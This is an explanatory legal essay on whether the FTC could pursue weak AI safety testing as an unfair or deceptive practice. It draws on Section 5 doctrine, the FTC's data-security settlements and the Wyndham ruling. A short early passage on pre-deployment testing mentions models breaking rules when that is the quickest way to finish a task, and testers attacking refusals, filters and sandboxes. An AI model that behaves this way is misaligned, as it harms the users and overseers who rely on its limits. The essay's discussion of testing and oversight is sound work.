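# Can inadequate AI safety practices be prosecuted as unfair trade practices?

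## What does US law mean by an unfair or deceptive trade practice?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the broadest consumer protection law in the United States. It forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and leaves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to work out which practices those are. The FTC has since applied those words to cigarette labels, pest-control contracts, tractors and weak data security. Whether they also cover a company that releases an artificial intelligence model without testing it properly became a practical question in 2026. That September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one day after technology executives signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

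To "prosecute" an unfair practice here means to bring a civil case against the company. The FTC has no criminal jurisdiction, though it can refer a case to the Justice Department, according to *Federal Trade Commission*, a page by the law firm Dynamis LLP. The agency uses "prosecution" for what its lawyers do in a civil hearing.

People look to this old law because Congress has not passed a newer one. No general federal statute requires developers to test a model before release. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026 but none had reached the House floor. The pending FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced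 AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Another proposal would have the Energy Department run a testing program for advanced AI. President Trump opposed new restrictions and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He did not name a statute, but Section 5 is an obvious candidate for the regulatory power. The November midterms could still lead to a federal standard, though *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) treats this as only a possibility.

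Section 5 covers almost every company. The official text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* exempts banks, federal credit unions, common carriers, airlines and a few others, but not AI developers. The FTC Act defines a corporation as a body organized for its own profit or that of its members, so a purely charitable laboratory could argue that Section 5 does not cover it. Section 5 also covers foreign developers whose conduct causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, but that clause lapses on September 30, 2027, unless Congress renews it.

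### What there is to test

A generative model is a program trained on very large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or sound. Its developers do not write its behavior line by line, so they have to run it to find out what it will do. Pre-deployment testing takes place before the model is released to the public or connected to a real computer system. Testers check what the model is able to do, such as whether it could break into a company's network or coach a novice through making a toxin. They also check what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it breaks a rule when that is the quickest way to finish a task.

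They also attack the safeguards that keep a model from causing harm, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and isolated environments for trying out AI agents, which are models that take actions by themselves. All such testing covers only a sample of a model's behavior. A model can pass and still fail for a user who words a request in a way no tester thought of, so the legal argument is likely to be about how much testing is enough.

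### How "unfair" got its meaning

In 1914 Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" and chose not to list them. A Senate committee had considered a list but concluded that, even if the law named twenty practices, "it would be quite possible to invent others". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes this passage in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Courts at first interpreted the 1914 wording as protecting only competitors, so a practice that cheated customers without hurting a rival could fall outside the law. Congress closed that gap in 1938 by adding a ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices.

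For the next quarter of a century the FTC made little of the difference between the two adjectives. Beales, a former director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, writes that it largely ignored the word "or" and called whatever it objected to unfair and deceptive together. That changed in 1964 with a rule on cigarette advertising and labeling. In the statement that accompanied the rule, the FTC named three factors that make a practice unfair:

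- it offends public policy, as statutes, the common law or other established sources express it;
- it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous;
- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or to competitors or other businesses.

The FTC lost *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* in the Supreme Court in 1972, but the Court quoted these factors in a footnote with apparent approval. It also accepted that substantial injury could be enough without the other two.

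The agency took the footnote as encouragement. For example, it proposed that advertisers of over-the-counter drugs use only the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. According to Beales, nobody examined whether other wording hurt anyone. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary foods during children's programs, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026); Beales describes the plan more broadly as an attempt to ban all advertising directed to children. The Washington Post's editorial board wrote that the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny". Congress withheld funding and shut the FTC for several days, barred it from issuing new rules that restricted advertising as unfair, and did not reauthorize the agency for fourteen years.

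Beales has little sympathy for the commission of the 1970s. On a rival reading, its initiatives were popular, the backlash came from businesses whose profits they threatened, and the doctrine later narrowed more because of the outlook of the officials who took over the agency than because its wording changed. If that reading is right, a commission willing to act on AI has more room to do so than its recent record suggests.

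Both sides accept that the wording changed. In December 1980 all five FTC commissioners signed a policy statement, in the form of a letter to two senators, that made consumer injury the main part of the unfairness test. The commissioners dropped unethical conduct as a separate ground because they thought truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. Public policy became mainly a kind of evidence, although they said a very clear policy might still decide a case alone. Congress removed that possibility in 1994, when it wrote the test into the statute as § 45(n).

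### The three elements

Under § 45(n), the FTC may not declare a practice unfair unless it establishes that the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice does not bring them or competition benefits that outweigh it. Meeting these conditions may not always be sufficient, since the word "unless" sets a minimum, and the Third Circuit left the point open.

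Substantial injury usually means financial loss, but the 1980 statement also covers unwarranted risks to health and safety. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not either. A small loss spread over many people can be enough. In 1986 the FTC ruled against Orkin, a pest-control company that had broken 207,000 fixed-price contracts by raising the annual fee. The increase cost each customer about seven dollars a year and brought in more than $7.5 million. The harm does not have to have happened yet. The statute covers acts "likely to cause" substantial injury, and the FTC said in a footnote to the 1980 statement that a "significant risk of concrete harm" can be enough. A case about a poorly tested model would have to start by showing such a risk.

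The FTC starts by assuming that buyers can avoid injury by comparing products and declining to buy, and it steps in when a seller interferes with that choice. One of its examples is a repairman who takes a home appliance apart for "inspection" and refuses to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. In a footnote more relevant to software, the commissioners wrote that consumers could in some sense avoid any injury by hiring independent experts to test every product in advance, but that this may cost too much to be practical for individuals.

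When the FTC weighs a practice's benefits, it also considers the drawbacks of a remedy. In 1980 it listed paperwork, regulatory burdens and reduced incentives to innovate among those drawbacks. A developer defending a quick release would no doubt cite that list.

Section 45(n) lets the FTC treat public policy "as evidence to be considered with all other evidence," but not as a primary basis for finding a practice unfair. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). FTC lawyers could cite those laws in support of a case, but they would still have to prove the injury. The laws might be weak support, because under the 1980 statement the policy should be widely shared, and these come from only three states.

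FTC commissioners still disagree about how strictly to read the elements. Andrew Ferguson dissented from the agency's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalizing a general-purpose tool because other people might misuse it. Two years later, he was chairing the FTC, which investigates AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recalls the dissent while discussing the agency's more recent position.

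### Deception

The test for deception comes from a second policy letter, which the FTC (1983) sent to Congress over the dissent of two commissioners. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Bait and switch is a common example of deception. A shop advertises a television for $200, has no intention of selling it at that price, and steers customers toward a $600 set. The offer is not genuine, a reasonable shopper would believe it, and the price is material because it affects the decision to visit. The FTC does not need to find a shopper who was misled, because the offer only has to be likely to mislead. But a claim is not deceptive merely because a few people misunderstand it. The FTC's example is "Danish pastry", which a baker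 can sell without deceiving anyone even if a few people believe that all of it comes from Denmark. Express claims count as material without further proof, and the FTC treats information about safety as material too.

The FTC does not have to weigh offsetting benefits to prove deception. Beales calls deception a shortcut because the FTC can skip this step, as a material falsehood almost never has benefits worth weighing. Deception is therefore easier to prove than unfairness, provided the company has said something false or left out something it needed to say.

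One failure can meet both tests. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham in 2012 after hackers stole the payment card information of more than 619,000 consumers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham-branded hotels stored card details in readable text, and pleaded this and other lapses as unfair because they unnecessarily exposed customers' data to theft. Wyndham's online privacy policy described encryption that protected credit card numbers from hacking, so the FTC also pleaded the gap between the policy and the practice as deceptive. The FTC could have brought the unfairness claim without the privacy policy, and the deception claim even if no hacker had broken in.

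A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive, so a company that makes no safety claims can still break the law. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray out hot fuel, and it did not adequately warn buyers. In 1984 the FTC held that this failure to warn was unfair but not deceptive. Accidents affected fewer than one in 100,000 machines, too few to falsify the implied promise that a tractor is fit for use. The failure was unfair because the injuries were substantial, a warning would have cost very little, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

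### How a case proceeds

FTC investigations are generally private at first. The main tool in a consumer protection matter is the civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents or objects, testify, or answer questions in writing. Press reports tend to call these demands subpoenas, as CBS News did in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), but an ordinary subpoena cannot require written answers. With a demand, the FTC could ask a developer for its test results and for an explanation of why it went ahead with a release. A company that objects can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

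If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. Many companies settle at this point. The company signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the resulting order in court (FTC, 2025). The FTC publishes the proposed order, normally for thirty days of comment, and then decides whether to make it final.

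A company that contests the complaint has a trial before an administrative law judge, where FTC staff argue the case against it. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, the body that issued the complaint. If they order the company to cease and desist, it has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals for review. The court must accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supports them, but it decides questions of law itself.

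The FTC can also skip its own hearing and ask a federal district court for an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In principle, the words "about to violate" would let it act before a model came out, if it learned enough in time. It can make rules on unfair or deceptive practices too, but it must first have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and must offer informal hearings with some cross-examination.

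Whether a company settles or fights an FTC case also affects other companies. After issuing an order in a fully contested case, the FTC can seek civil penalties from any other company that knowingly engages in the same practice. Congress excluded consent orders from that power, so a settlement binds only the company that signed it.

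## How did the FTC create a data-security standard without a statute?

Congress has passed security rules for some kinds of information, such as medical records, bank customers' details and data about children, but no general federal law specifies how a retailer or a hotel must protect its customers' records. From 2002 the FTC filled much of that gap by settling individual cases. It first pursued companies that had broken their own promises about security, then companies that had made no such promise. It brought similar complaints so often that lawyers learned to predict them.

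### From broken promises to unfair security

The FTC's first data-security case concerned a single email. Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, ran a service that reminded subscribers to take or refill their medication. In June 2001 an employee wrote a program to email all 669 subscribers that the service was ending. The program put every address in the "To:" line, so each subscriber could see who the others were.

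The FTC's complaint (2002) quoted Lilly's privacy policy, which mentioned security measures such as industry-standard encryption. The leak had nothing to do with encryption, but the FTC read the policy more broadly. It argued that by promising privacy, Lilly had claimed to take steps "appropriate under the circumstances" to protect it, and that this claim was deceptive. According to the FTC, the employee who built the email program had never built one before, nobody experienced reviewed it, and Lilly did not test it internally before the email went out. The FTC's reading of the policy turned a vague promise into a duty of care, and the agency then had to argue how much care was appropriate.

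The FTC settled a second deception case, this one against Microsoft, in August 2002. Microsoft's Passport service let people sign in to many websites with one password and store their card numbers for shopping. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated Passport's security and had wrongly claimed that paying through it was generally safer than paying on the same site without it. This time the FTC did not allege a breach. "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," said Timothy Muris, the FTC's chairman at the time. eWeek's *Feds Chide Microsofts Passport* reported that Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, conceded that security which had seemed reasonable when Passport launched in 1999 no longer did, so the standard could rise while a product was on the market.

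Deception cases have an obvious weakness, which is that a company can avoid them by promising nothing. The FTC dealt with this in June 2005, when it settled with BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of 150 warehouse stores with about eight million members. Thieves had made counterfeit copies of cards used at BJ's stores and bought millions of dollars' worth of goods with them. Banks cancelled and reissued thousands of cards, and by May 2005 the outstanding claims against BJ's came to about $13 million. The FTC alleged that BJ's:

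- did not encrypt card data when sending it or storing it in its stores;
- broke the banks' security rules by storing card data for as long as 30 days, whether or not it still had a use for it;
- stored the data in files that anyone could open with commonly known default user names and passwords;
- did not use readily available measures to block unauthorized wireless connections;
- did too little to detect intruders or investigate security problems.

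The FTC's case against BJ's did not allege deception and was the first to rest solely on a failure to safeguard personal information, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case*. The agency alleged the three elements of unfairness: the fraud was a substantial injury, shoppers could not reasonably have avoided it, and no benefit outweighed it. The settlement order bound only BJ's, but on the day the FTC announced it, the agency's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, told a Senate committee that Section 5 already required any company holding sensitive data to have procedures to secure it, if failing to do so was likely to cause substantial harm. Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005) described both the settlement and her testimony to the law firm's clients.

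Goldman (2005), in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security*, complained that it was not clear what BJ's had done wrong, "except get caught, of course", or how its practices differed from those of other retailers. If they did not differ, he wrote, the case had significant implications for every business that handled credit cards. The FTC's complaint partly addresses his objection, since keeping card data for 30 days broke a written bank rule. The FTC's settlement did not compare the other four faults with other retailers' practices.

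### The same faults, again and again

The FTC made similar allegations in case after case, which allowed its complaints to be compared. In 2006 it brought an unfairness case against CardSystems Solutions, a company that processed card payments. It alleged that CardSystems had stored data in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days, used weak passwords, failed to use readily available measures to limit access to its network, and done too little to detect intruders. When the Third Circuit later compared this complaint with the one against Wyndham, it found a close match for every allegation.

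The Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* traces the pattern over a longer period. Its researchers collected 47 cases from 2002 to 2024 that the FTC had brought solely under Section 5. They set aside three about specific false claims, such as advertising a kind of encryption that a product did not have. In each of the other 44 complaints, the FTC used the word "reasonable" about security practices. These are some of the faults it named most often, with one less frequent fault, missing security updates, for comparison:

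| Fault | Complaints naming it |
|---|---|
| Storing personal data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known weaknesses open to attack | 17 |
| Failing to monitor or control access to the network | 14 |
| Training staff inadequately | 12 |
| Failing to test or audit systems | 11 |
| Allowing weak or easily guessed passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data after the need for it had passed | 10 |
| Running software without timely security updates | 5 |

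The FTC usually argued that a fault was unreasonable because the company should have foreseen the danger and could have prevented it cheaply. For example, the clothing company Guess had a website open to a common attack in which a hacker types database commands into a web page and the site carries them out. In its 2003 complaint against Guess, the FTC wrote that experts had been warning about such weaknesses since at least 1997 and that reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000. Nine complaints in the Atlantic Council's set mention this technique, the latest in 2023.

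The FTC's lawyers described the defenses a company had left out with phrases such as "readily available" and "free or low-cost." This argument fits the unfairness test in § 45(n), because a company can hardly claim that leaving out a free fix brought much benefit to consumers or competition. Years of public warnings also fit the test, because they help to show that injury was likely.

What counts as reasonable also depends on the company. Gibson Dunn's *The Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission’s Authority* quotes a 2014 statement in which the commissioners listed the relevant factors as the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of the available tools. The FTC also told Congress that year that in every case it had looked at a company's practices as a whole and challenged "multiple and systemic" failures.

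The practices the FTC faults have changed along with expert opinion. Between 2008 and 2011, it faulted four companies for not requiring regular password changes. Researchers then found that forced changes did not improve security. In 2016 the agency published a blog post suggesting that organizations rethink the practice, and no later complaint in the set mentions it. The FTC also began faulting companies for lacking multifactor authentication, which requires something more than a password, such as a code from a phone. In its 2018 complaint against Uber, it described this lack as one of the failures behind a breach, and it faulted three more companies for it between 2022 and 2024. The agency made both changes without issuing a rule.

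The complaints from those years show how much the FTC has come to expect of companies that store personal data. It faulted Drizly, an online marketplace for alcohol, for leaving passwords and access keys in code stored on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and share their work. The FTC noted that public reports of breaches had shown the danger since 2013 and that its own 2018 complaint against Uber had described the same problem. It thus expected Drizly to have learned from a case against a company in a different industry. In its 2024 case against Blackbaud, a software company, the FTC cited old faults (weak passwords, missing security updates and untested systems) and newer ones (no multifactor authentication, no monitoring for large transfers of data out of the network, and no schedule for deleting old records). Its orders against Drizly, Blackbaud and the education company Chegg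 required each to publish a schedule stating why it collects each kind of information, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it.

### A guide and a standard order

The FTC also gave advice outside its cases. In 2007 it published *Protecting Personal Information: A Guide for Business*, with a checklist for a "sound data security plan". It advised companies to consider encrypting sensitive data on their networks, check software makers' websites for warnings and install their fixes, use firewalls, require strong passwords, and limit access to employees with a business need. It also advised them to have a plan for responding to a breach and to investigate incidents immediately. The guide did not say that Section 5 required any of this, but a company that later suffered a breach would have trouble arguing that it had no notice of basic risks such as default passwords.

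The settlements' requirements were less specific than the checklist. Microsoft's 2002 order became the model for later orders for nearly two decades. The company had to put someone in charge of a written security program, identify risks to customers' information, design safeguards against them, regularly test or monitor the safeguards, and revise the program based on the results. An independent professional had to certify the program every two years. The BJ's order also required an outside audit every two years for 20 years, which became the usual term.

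This approach let the FTC write an order that would still make sense after two decades of new technology, and also require more than the case called for. In 2007 it required Guidance Software, which sold tools for investigating computer breaches, to supervise the security of its outside service providers, even though none of them had caused the company's problem. The Atlantic Council's researchers take this as a sign that the FTC was using individual orders to set wider norms. The clause became standard in later settlements.

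By January 2014 the FTC had reached its fiftieth data-security settlement, with GMR, a medical transcription company. In August 2015 the law-firm alert *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015) counted more than 50 enforcement actions. The Atlantic Council's count to 2024 is lower, at 47, because it leaves out cases that also relied on other statutes and cases about stolen equipment, careless disposal and dishonest insiders.

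These totals make the early unfairness standard look better established than it was, because many of the cases involved deception or a more specific law. When hackers first broke into Wyndham's network in April 2008, the FTC had alleged in only four or five complaints that poor cybersecurity was unfair.

### Can settlements make law?

The common law is the body of rules that judges build by deciding cases consistently with earlier ones. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that the FTC's settlements work in much the same way. They concede that a settlement is not technically a precedent for any other company, but they base their argument on how people inside and outside the agency use settlements.

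Toby Levin, an FTC attorney until 2005, told Solove and Hartzog that staff proposing a new case would typically cite earlier complaints and consent orders as precedent. If a settlement did not get enough attention, the agency might bring more cases or send warning letters to companies doing the same thing. Joel Winston, another former official, was surprised after entering private practice by how closely businesses and their lawyers read the settlements, and said they seemed to "analyze literally every word of the complaint and order". Solove and Hartzog found hardly any reported inconsistencies between settlements. They also argue that a vague standard naturally becomes more specific as an agency applies it, just as courts have developed detailed rules about negligence. They support this with their own list of inadequate security practices, drawn from years of complaints.

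Critics reply that the resemblance to common law is superficial. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) quotes Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, who held that the common law consists of general principles, which cases only illustrate and explain. An FTC complaint sets out what a company allegedly did wrong, but no judge has heard the company's answer or explained which failure mattered. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law”* adds that the FTC's procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation that it probably produces different rules than courts would.

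Solove and Hartzog answer some of these criticisms. The public can comment on a proposed settlement, commissioners sometimes publish dissents, and terms that a company has accepted are likely to be workable for that company. But they acknowledge that the same terms may not be workable for others, and that the FTC could in theory pressure small companies into terms it wanted to apply to large ones. They doubt the FTC has done this, because it has also pursued the biggest internet companies.

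A harder problem for their view is that a settlement never clears a company. Courts sometimes rule for the defendant, and other companies can learn from those rulings how much is enough. The FTC's settlements describe only companies that allegedly did too little. David Vladeck, a former head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" over data security. That is reassuring for a company with decent defenses, but it also means that the settlements cannot show where adequate security begins. A company choosing between two expensive security programs needs to know that, unlike one that has left its default passwords in place.

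The two sides also disagree about who reads these documents. The slides *FTC's UnCommon Law* (2015) assert that the FTC's guidance does not broadly inform industry or change its security norms, which is hard to reconcile with Winston's account. Both may be right about different companies, since a firm with privacy lawyers will hear about a new settlement and a small laboratory may not. In the Wyndham appeal, the judges asked how a business in 2008 would have known to consult FTC complaints. The agency's lawyer replied that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the FTC is doing, but could not give an example of the FTC telling the public to consult them.

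The judges found the consent orders "of little use" for working out what Section 5 requires, because a company that signs one admits nothing and the terms concern its future conduct. They found the complaints more helpful because the commissioners vote on each one, which shows what practices they believe are unfair. According to Andrews (2017), *Federal Court’s Embrace of FTC Data-Breach Settlements as “Common Law”*, a federal district court in Washington state went further in 2017 and accepted the settlements as a source of common law. Andrews, who had been one of the lawyers on a brief supporting Wyndham, considers the ruling a threat to due process.

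The critics have the better argument about legal authority, but it matters in practice only when a company refuses to settle, and none refused during the first ten years. As late as 2020, Becker wrote in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* that all but one of the FTC's unfairness cases over data breaches had ended in consent decrees.

### Why it worked

Settlements were more practical for the FTC than writing a general security rule. The procedure for making rules under Section 5 is so slow that, according to two lawyers whom Solove and Hartzog quote, the agency had not used it for 32 years as of 2010. Several features of data security also made settlements effective.

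Breaches were common and tended to come to light. The FTC had just over 1,100 employees in 2012 for all its work, and relied heavily on complaints, press reports and companies' own disclosures to find cases. Card theft leads to fraudulent charges, which banks and customers notice even when the company misses the breach. Wyndham learned of one intrusion only after cardholders complained to a credit card company. Because hackers kept using the same methods, the FTC could bring the same charge many times.

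The FTC could also point to losses that were easy to count, with $13 million in claims against BJ's and at least $10.6 million in fraud after the Wyndham breaches. It had a harder task when the injury was a loss of privacy. GMR's contractor had left medical notes where anyone with a search engine could find them, including notes on children's examinations and psychiatric disorders. GMR settled, so no judge decided whether exposure alone was a substantial injury. LabMD, a medical testing company, later fought the FTC over a similar question.

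Security experts had already agreed on much of what companies should do. The FTC could cite warnings, bank rules and free software that existed before the breach, rather than invent a rule against default passwords or work out for itself how to stop a database attack. To build a standard for AI testing in the same way, it would need comparable agreement among people who test models.

Finally, companies had good reasons to settle. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so most companies that settled privacy cases paid nothing. They also avoided the cost of a trial and did not have to admit wrongdoing. Rich companies settled as well as small ones, and Google and Facebook both accepted similar terms in privacy cases. In return, companies agreed to years of supervision and, as of 2014, faced a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation of the settlement order.

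Another reason, according to Solove and Hartzog, is that courts deferred heavily to the FTC's reading of its own statute. That reason has been much weaker since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the general rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. A company that fights the FTC today has a better chance of persuading a court to read Section 5 differently.

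## What did the courts decide in Wyndham?

Wyndham asked a federal district court in New Jersey to dismiss the FTC's unfairness claim, which was the first serious court challenge the agency had faced over data security. The company argued that Section 5 did not cover data security and that, even if it did, the FTC had not told companies what they had to do. The district court rejected both arguments in 2014, and the Third Circuit did the same on August 24, 2015. The Third Circuit's ruling strongly supports applying unfairness law to a technology that no general statute regulates, although neither court decided whether Wyndham had broken the law.

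### Three break-ins

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. It required each hotel to buy a computer system that stored guests' names, addresses and card details, and to set it up to Wyndham's specifications. Wyndham's network linked these systems to its data center in Phoenix, so a hacker who got into one hotel's system might be able to reach the others.

According to the FTC's complaint, hackers first used that route in April 2008. They entered a Phoenix hotel's local network, then guessed user names and passwords until they got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers got in again and took about 50,000 people's card details from 39 hotels. Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent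 charges. It then found the first attack's malicious software on computers at more than 30 hotels. In late 2009 a third break-in exposed about 69,000 more customers at 28 hotels. Together the three attacks account for the 619,000 consumers and $10.6 million in fraud already mentioned.

Many of the alleged failures were basic. At least one hotel used "micros" as both the user ID and the password for remote access to a system made by Micros Systems. Wyndham let another hotel connect to its network with an operating system that had not received a security update in over three years. Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points between the hotels, its own network and the internet. It also lacked an adequate list of the computers on its network, so it could not trace the source of at least one attack.

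These were only allegations. When a company asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. Judge Esther Salas refused to dismiss the case in April 2014, but wrote that she was not giving the FTC "a blank check" to sue every business that gets hacked. She allowed Wyndham to appeal her unfairness ruling before trial. The Third Circuit agreed to consider whether the FTC's power over unfair practices covers cybersecurity and whether Wyndham had fair notice that its practices could violate the law.

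### Was weak security unfair?

On appeal, Wyndham argued that the ordinary meaning of "unfair" added requirements to the three in § 45(n). The judges thought this was possible, but none of the requirements Wyndham proposed helped its case.

Wyndham first argued that a company acts unfairly only if its behavior is unscrupulous or unethical, citing a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Brother*. The judges found no such rule in that decision and noted that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Sperry & Hutchinson*. The FTC therefore does not have to prove bad motives, which would be difficult in a case about careless engineering.

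Wyndham also cited a dictionary that defined "unfair" as "not equitable". The judges replied that a company does not act equitably when it attracts customers with a privacy policy, spends too little on security to keep its promise, exposes them to financial loss and keeps the profits. This answer depends heavily on the privacy policy, which the FTC had also used to argue that customers could not have avoided the injury by choosing a different hotel chain, because Wyndham had told them that its security met industry standards. Wyndham did not dispute this argument, so the judges did not decide whether customers could have avoided the injury if Wyndham had promised nothing. They did mention an argument that shoppers may care about privacy and still be unable to take it into account when they pay by card. A company that says nothing about its product's safety could still argue that its customers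 could have avoided the injury.

Wyndham next argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. The judges wrote that Wyndham had offered no authority for this principle and that "we can think of none ourselves". Under ordinary negligence law, a company can be liable for harm that others, even criminals, inflict if the company made the harm easier and could have foreseen it. Wyndham did not claim that the break-ins were unforeseeable, and the judges thought such a claim would be especially implausible for the second and third. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer if criminals misuse its model in a predictable way.

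Finally, Wyndham warned that if the FTC won, it could regulate the locks on hotel room doors, require an armed guard at every store and sue supermarkets that are "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". The judges called this alarmist and replied that if Wyndham were a supermarket that left out so many banana peels that 619,000 customers fell, it would hardly deserve immunity. They did not say how many falls would be enough for liability, so any limit has to come from the injury and cost conditions in § 45(n).

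### Had Congress taken the power away?

Wyndham pointed to three laws on specific kinds of data. Congress had told the FTC to help write rules on disposing of consumer data, to set security standards for financial institutions, and to regulate how children's websites collect information. Wyndham argued that these instructions would make no sense if the FTC already had general authority over data security.

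Wyndham compared its case to *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. But the FDA had for decades denied having that authority, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws during that time. If the FDA's general statute had covered tobacco, the agency would have had to ban products that Congress had chosen to regulate and leave on sale. The Third Circuit saw no such conflict between Section 5 and the newer privacy laws, because those laws gave the FTC duties and powers it did not already have. They required it to write rules, which Section 5 only allowed it to do. The children's privacy law also let it use a faster procedure, and the law on financial institutions relaxed the injury conditions.

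Wyndham also argued that the FTC had repeatedly asked Congress for the authority it now claimed. The judges read the agency's statements differently. In 1998 and 2000, the FTC had said it could not make companies adopt broad privacy policies, including giving customers a choice about how their data was used. Those policies would have covered companies that merely collected information, without causing the kind of injury that unfairness usually requires. In 2011, FTC officials told Congress that failing to take reasonable security measures could be unfair.

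Wyndham drew a similar inference from cybersecurity bills that Congress had considered but not passed. The judges responded in a footnote, quoting a Supreme Court warning that failed proposals are "particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier law. An AI developer would therefore probably not succeed by arguing that Congress would not be debating AI testing bills if Section 5 already applied. A new statute that conflicted with an FTC case would be a much better defense.

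### How much warning did Wyndham deserve?

The Due Process Clause of the Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law that gives a person of ordinary intelligence no fair notice of what it forbids. Wyndham complained that the FTC had never specified which security measures a company needed, though it did not really deny knowing that poor cybersecurity could be unfair.

Judge Salas understood Wyndham to argue that the FTC must issue regulations before it sues, and rejected that argument. On appeal, Wyndham called this reading of its position a straw man. It accepted that an agency can develop its standards through individual cases, as long as companies get fair notice.

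The Constitution requires the most notice for criminal laws and much less for civil laws that regulate business, because companies can be expected to look up the law before they act. A business lacks fair notice of such a civil law only if the standard is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

Wyndham wanted a much stricter test, under which a company must be able to know with "ascertainable certainty" what an agency requires. Courts had applied this test where they had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law or regulation. The Third Circuit explained that deference calls for clearer notice because an agency's interpretation is harder to predict than a court's. A court looks for the best reading of a statute, which a company's lawyers can predict using the same methods as the judges. An agency that receives deference can choose any reasonable reading, including one that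 demands more of companies than the best reading would, and its choice may depend on technical expertise or the politics of the current administration.

Wyndham had undermined its own claim to this stricter test. When the FTC asked Judge Salas to defer to an early ruling in the agency's case against LabMD, Wyndham argued that the ruling deserved no deference. The Third Circuit counted seven times that Wyndham had said no FTC rule or decision on cybersecurity deserved deference. The court accepted that position. With no FTC interpretation to defer to, it had to interpret the statute itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

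The judges described the standard in § 45(n) as "far from precise", but thought companies could tell from it that they would face a cost-benefit analysis. The benefits of stronger security depend on how likely and how large the harms to consumers would be without it, counting only harms that they cannot reasonably avoid. The costs are those that consumers would bear if the company invested in stronger security, presumably through higher prices.

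Suppose a hotel chain could spend $50,000 a year on firewalls that would cut the annual chance of a $10 million theft from 5% to 1%. The firewalls would reduce the expected loss by $400,000 a year, from $500,000 to $100,000, so a chain that refused to buy them would have a weak defense. If the same protection cost $1 million a year, refusing would be easier to justify. The judges did not attempt a calculation like this for Wyndham, and companies rarely know such probabilities well.

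The judges acknowledged that some cases would be close, but held that a company has no constitutional right to a standard that removes all doubt. A company has fair notice if it can "reasonably foresee that a court could construe its conduct" as unfair. This standard is easy for the FTC to meet, because it is enough that the company could foresee that it might lose.

The alleged conduct was far from borderline, because the FTC accused Wyndham of leaving out security measures rather than choosing weak ones. It alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, did not encrypt certain customer files, and did not make some users change their default passwords. Wyndham barely argued that such practices could pass a cost-benefit test. The judges found one relevant sentence in its reply brief and dismissed it as "Too little and too late."

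The judges gave particular weight to the repeated attacks. They wrote that, at least after the second one, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could rule against it. Past incidents can therefore give a company notice even when no regulator has published a rule, although this reasoning is less useful against a company that has not yet had an incident.

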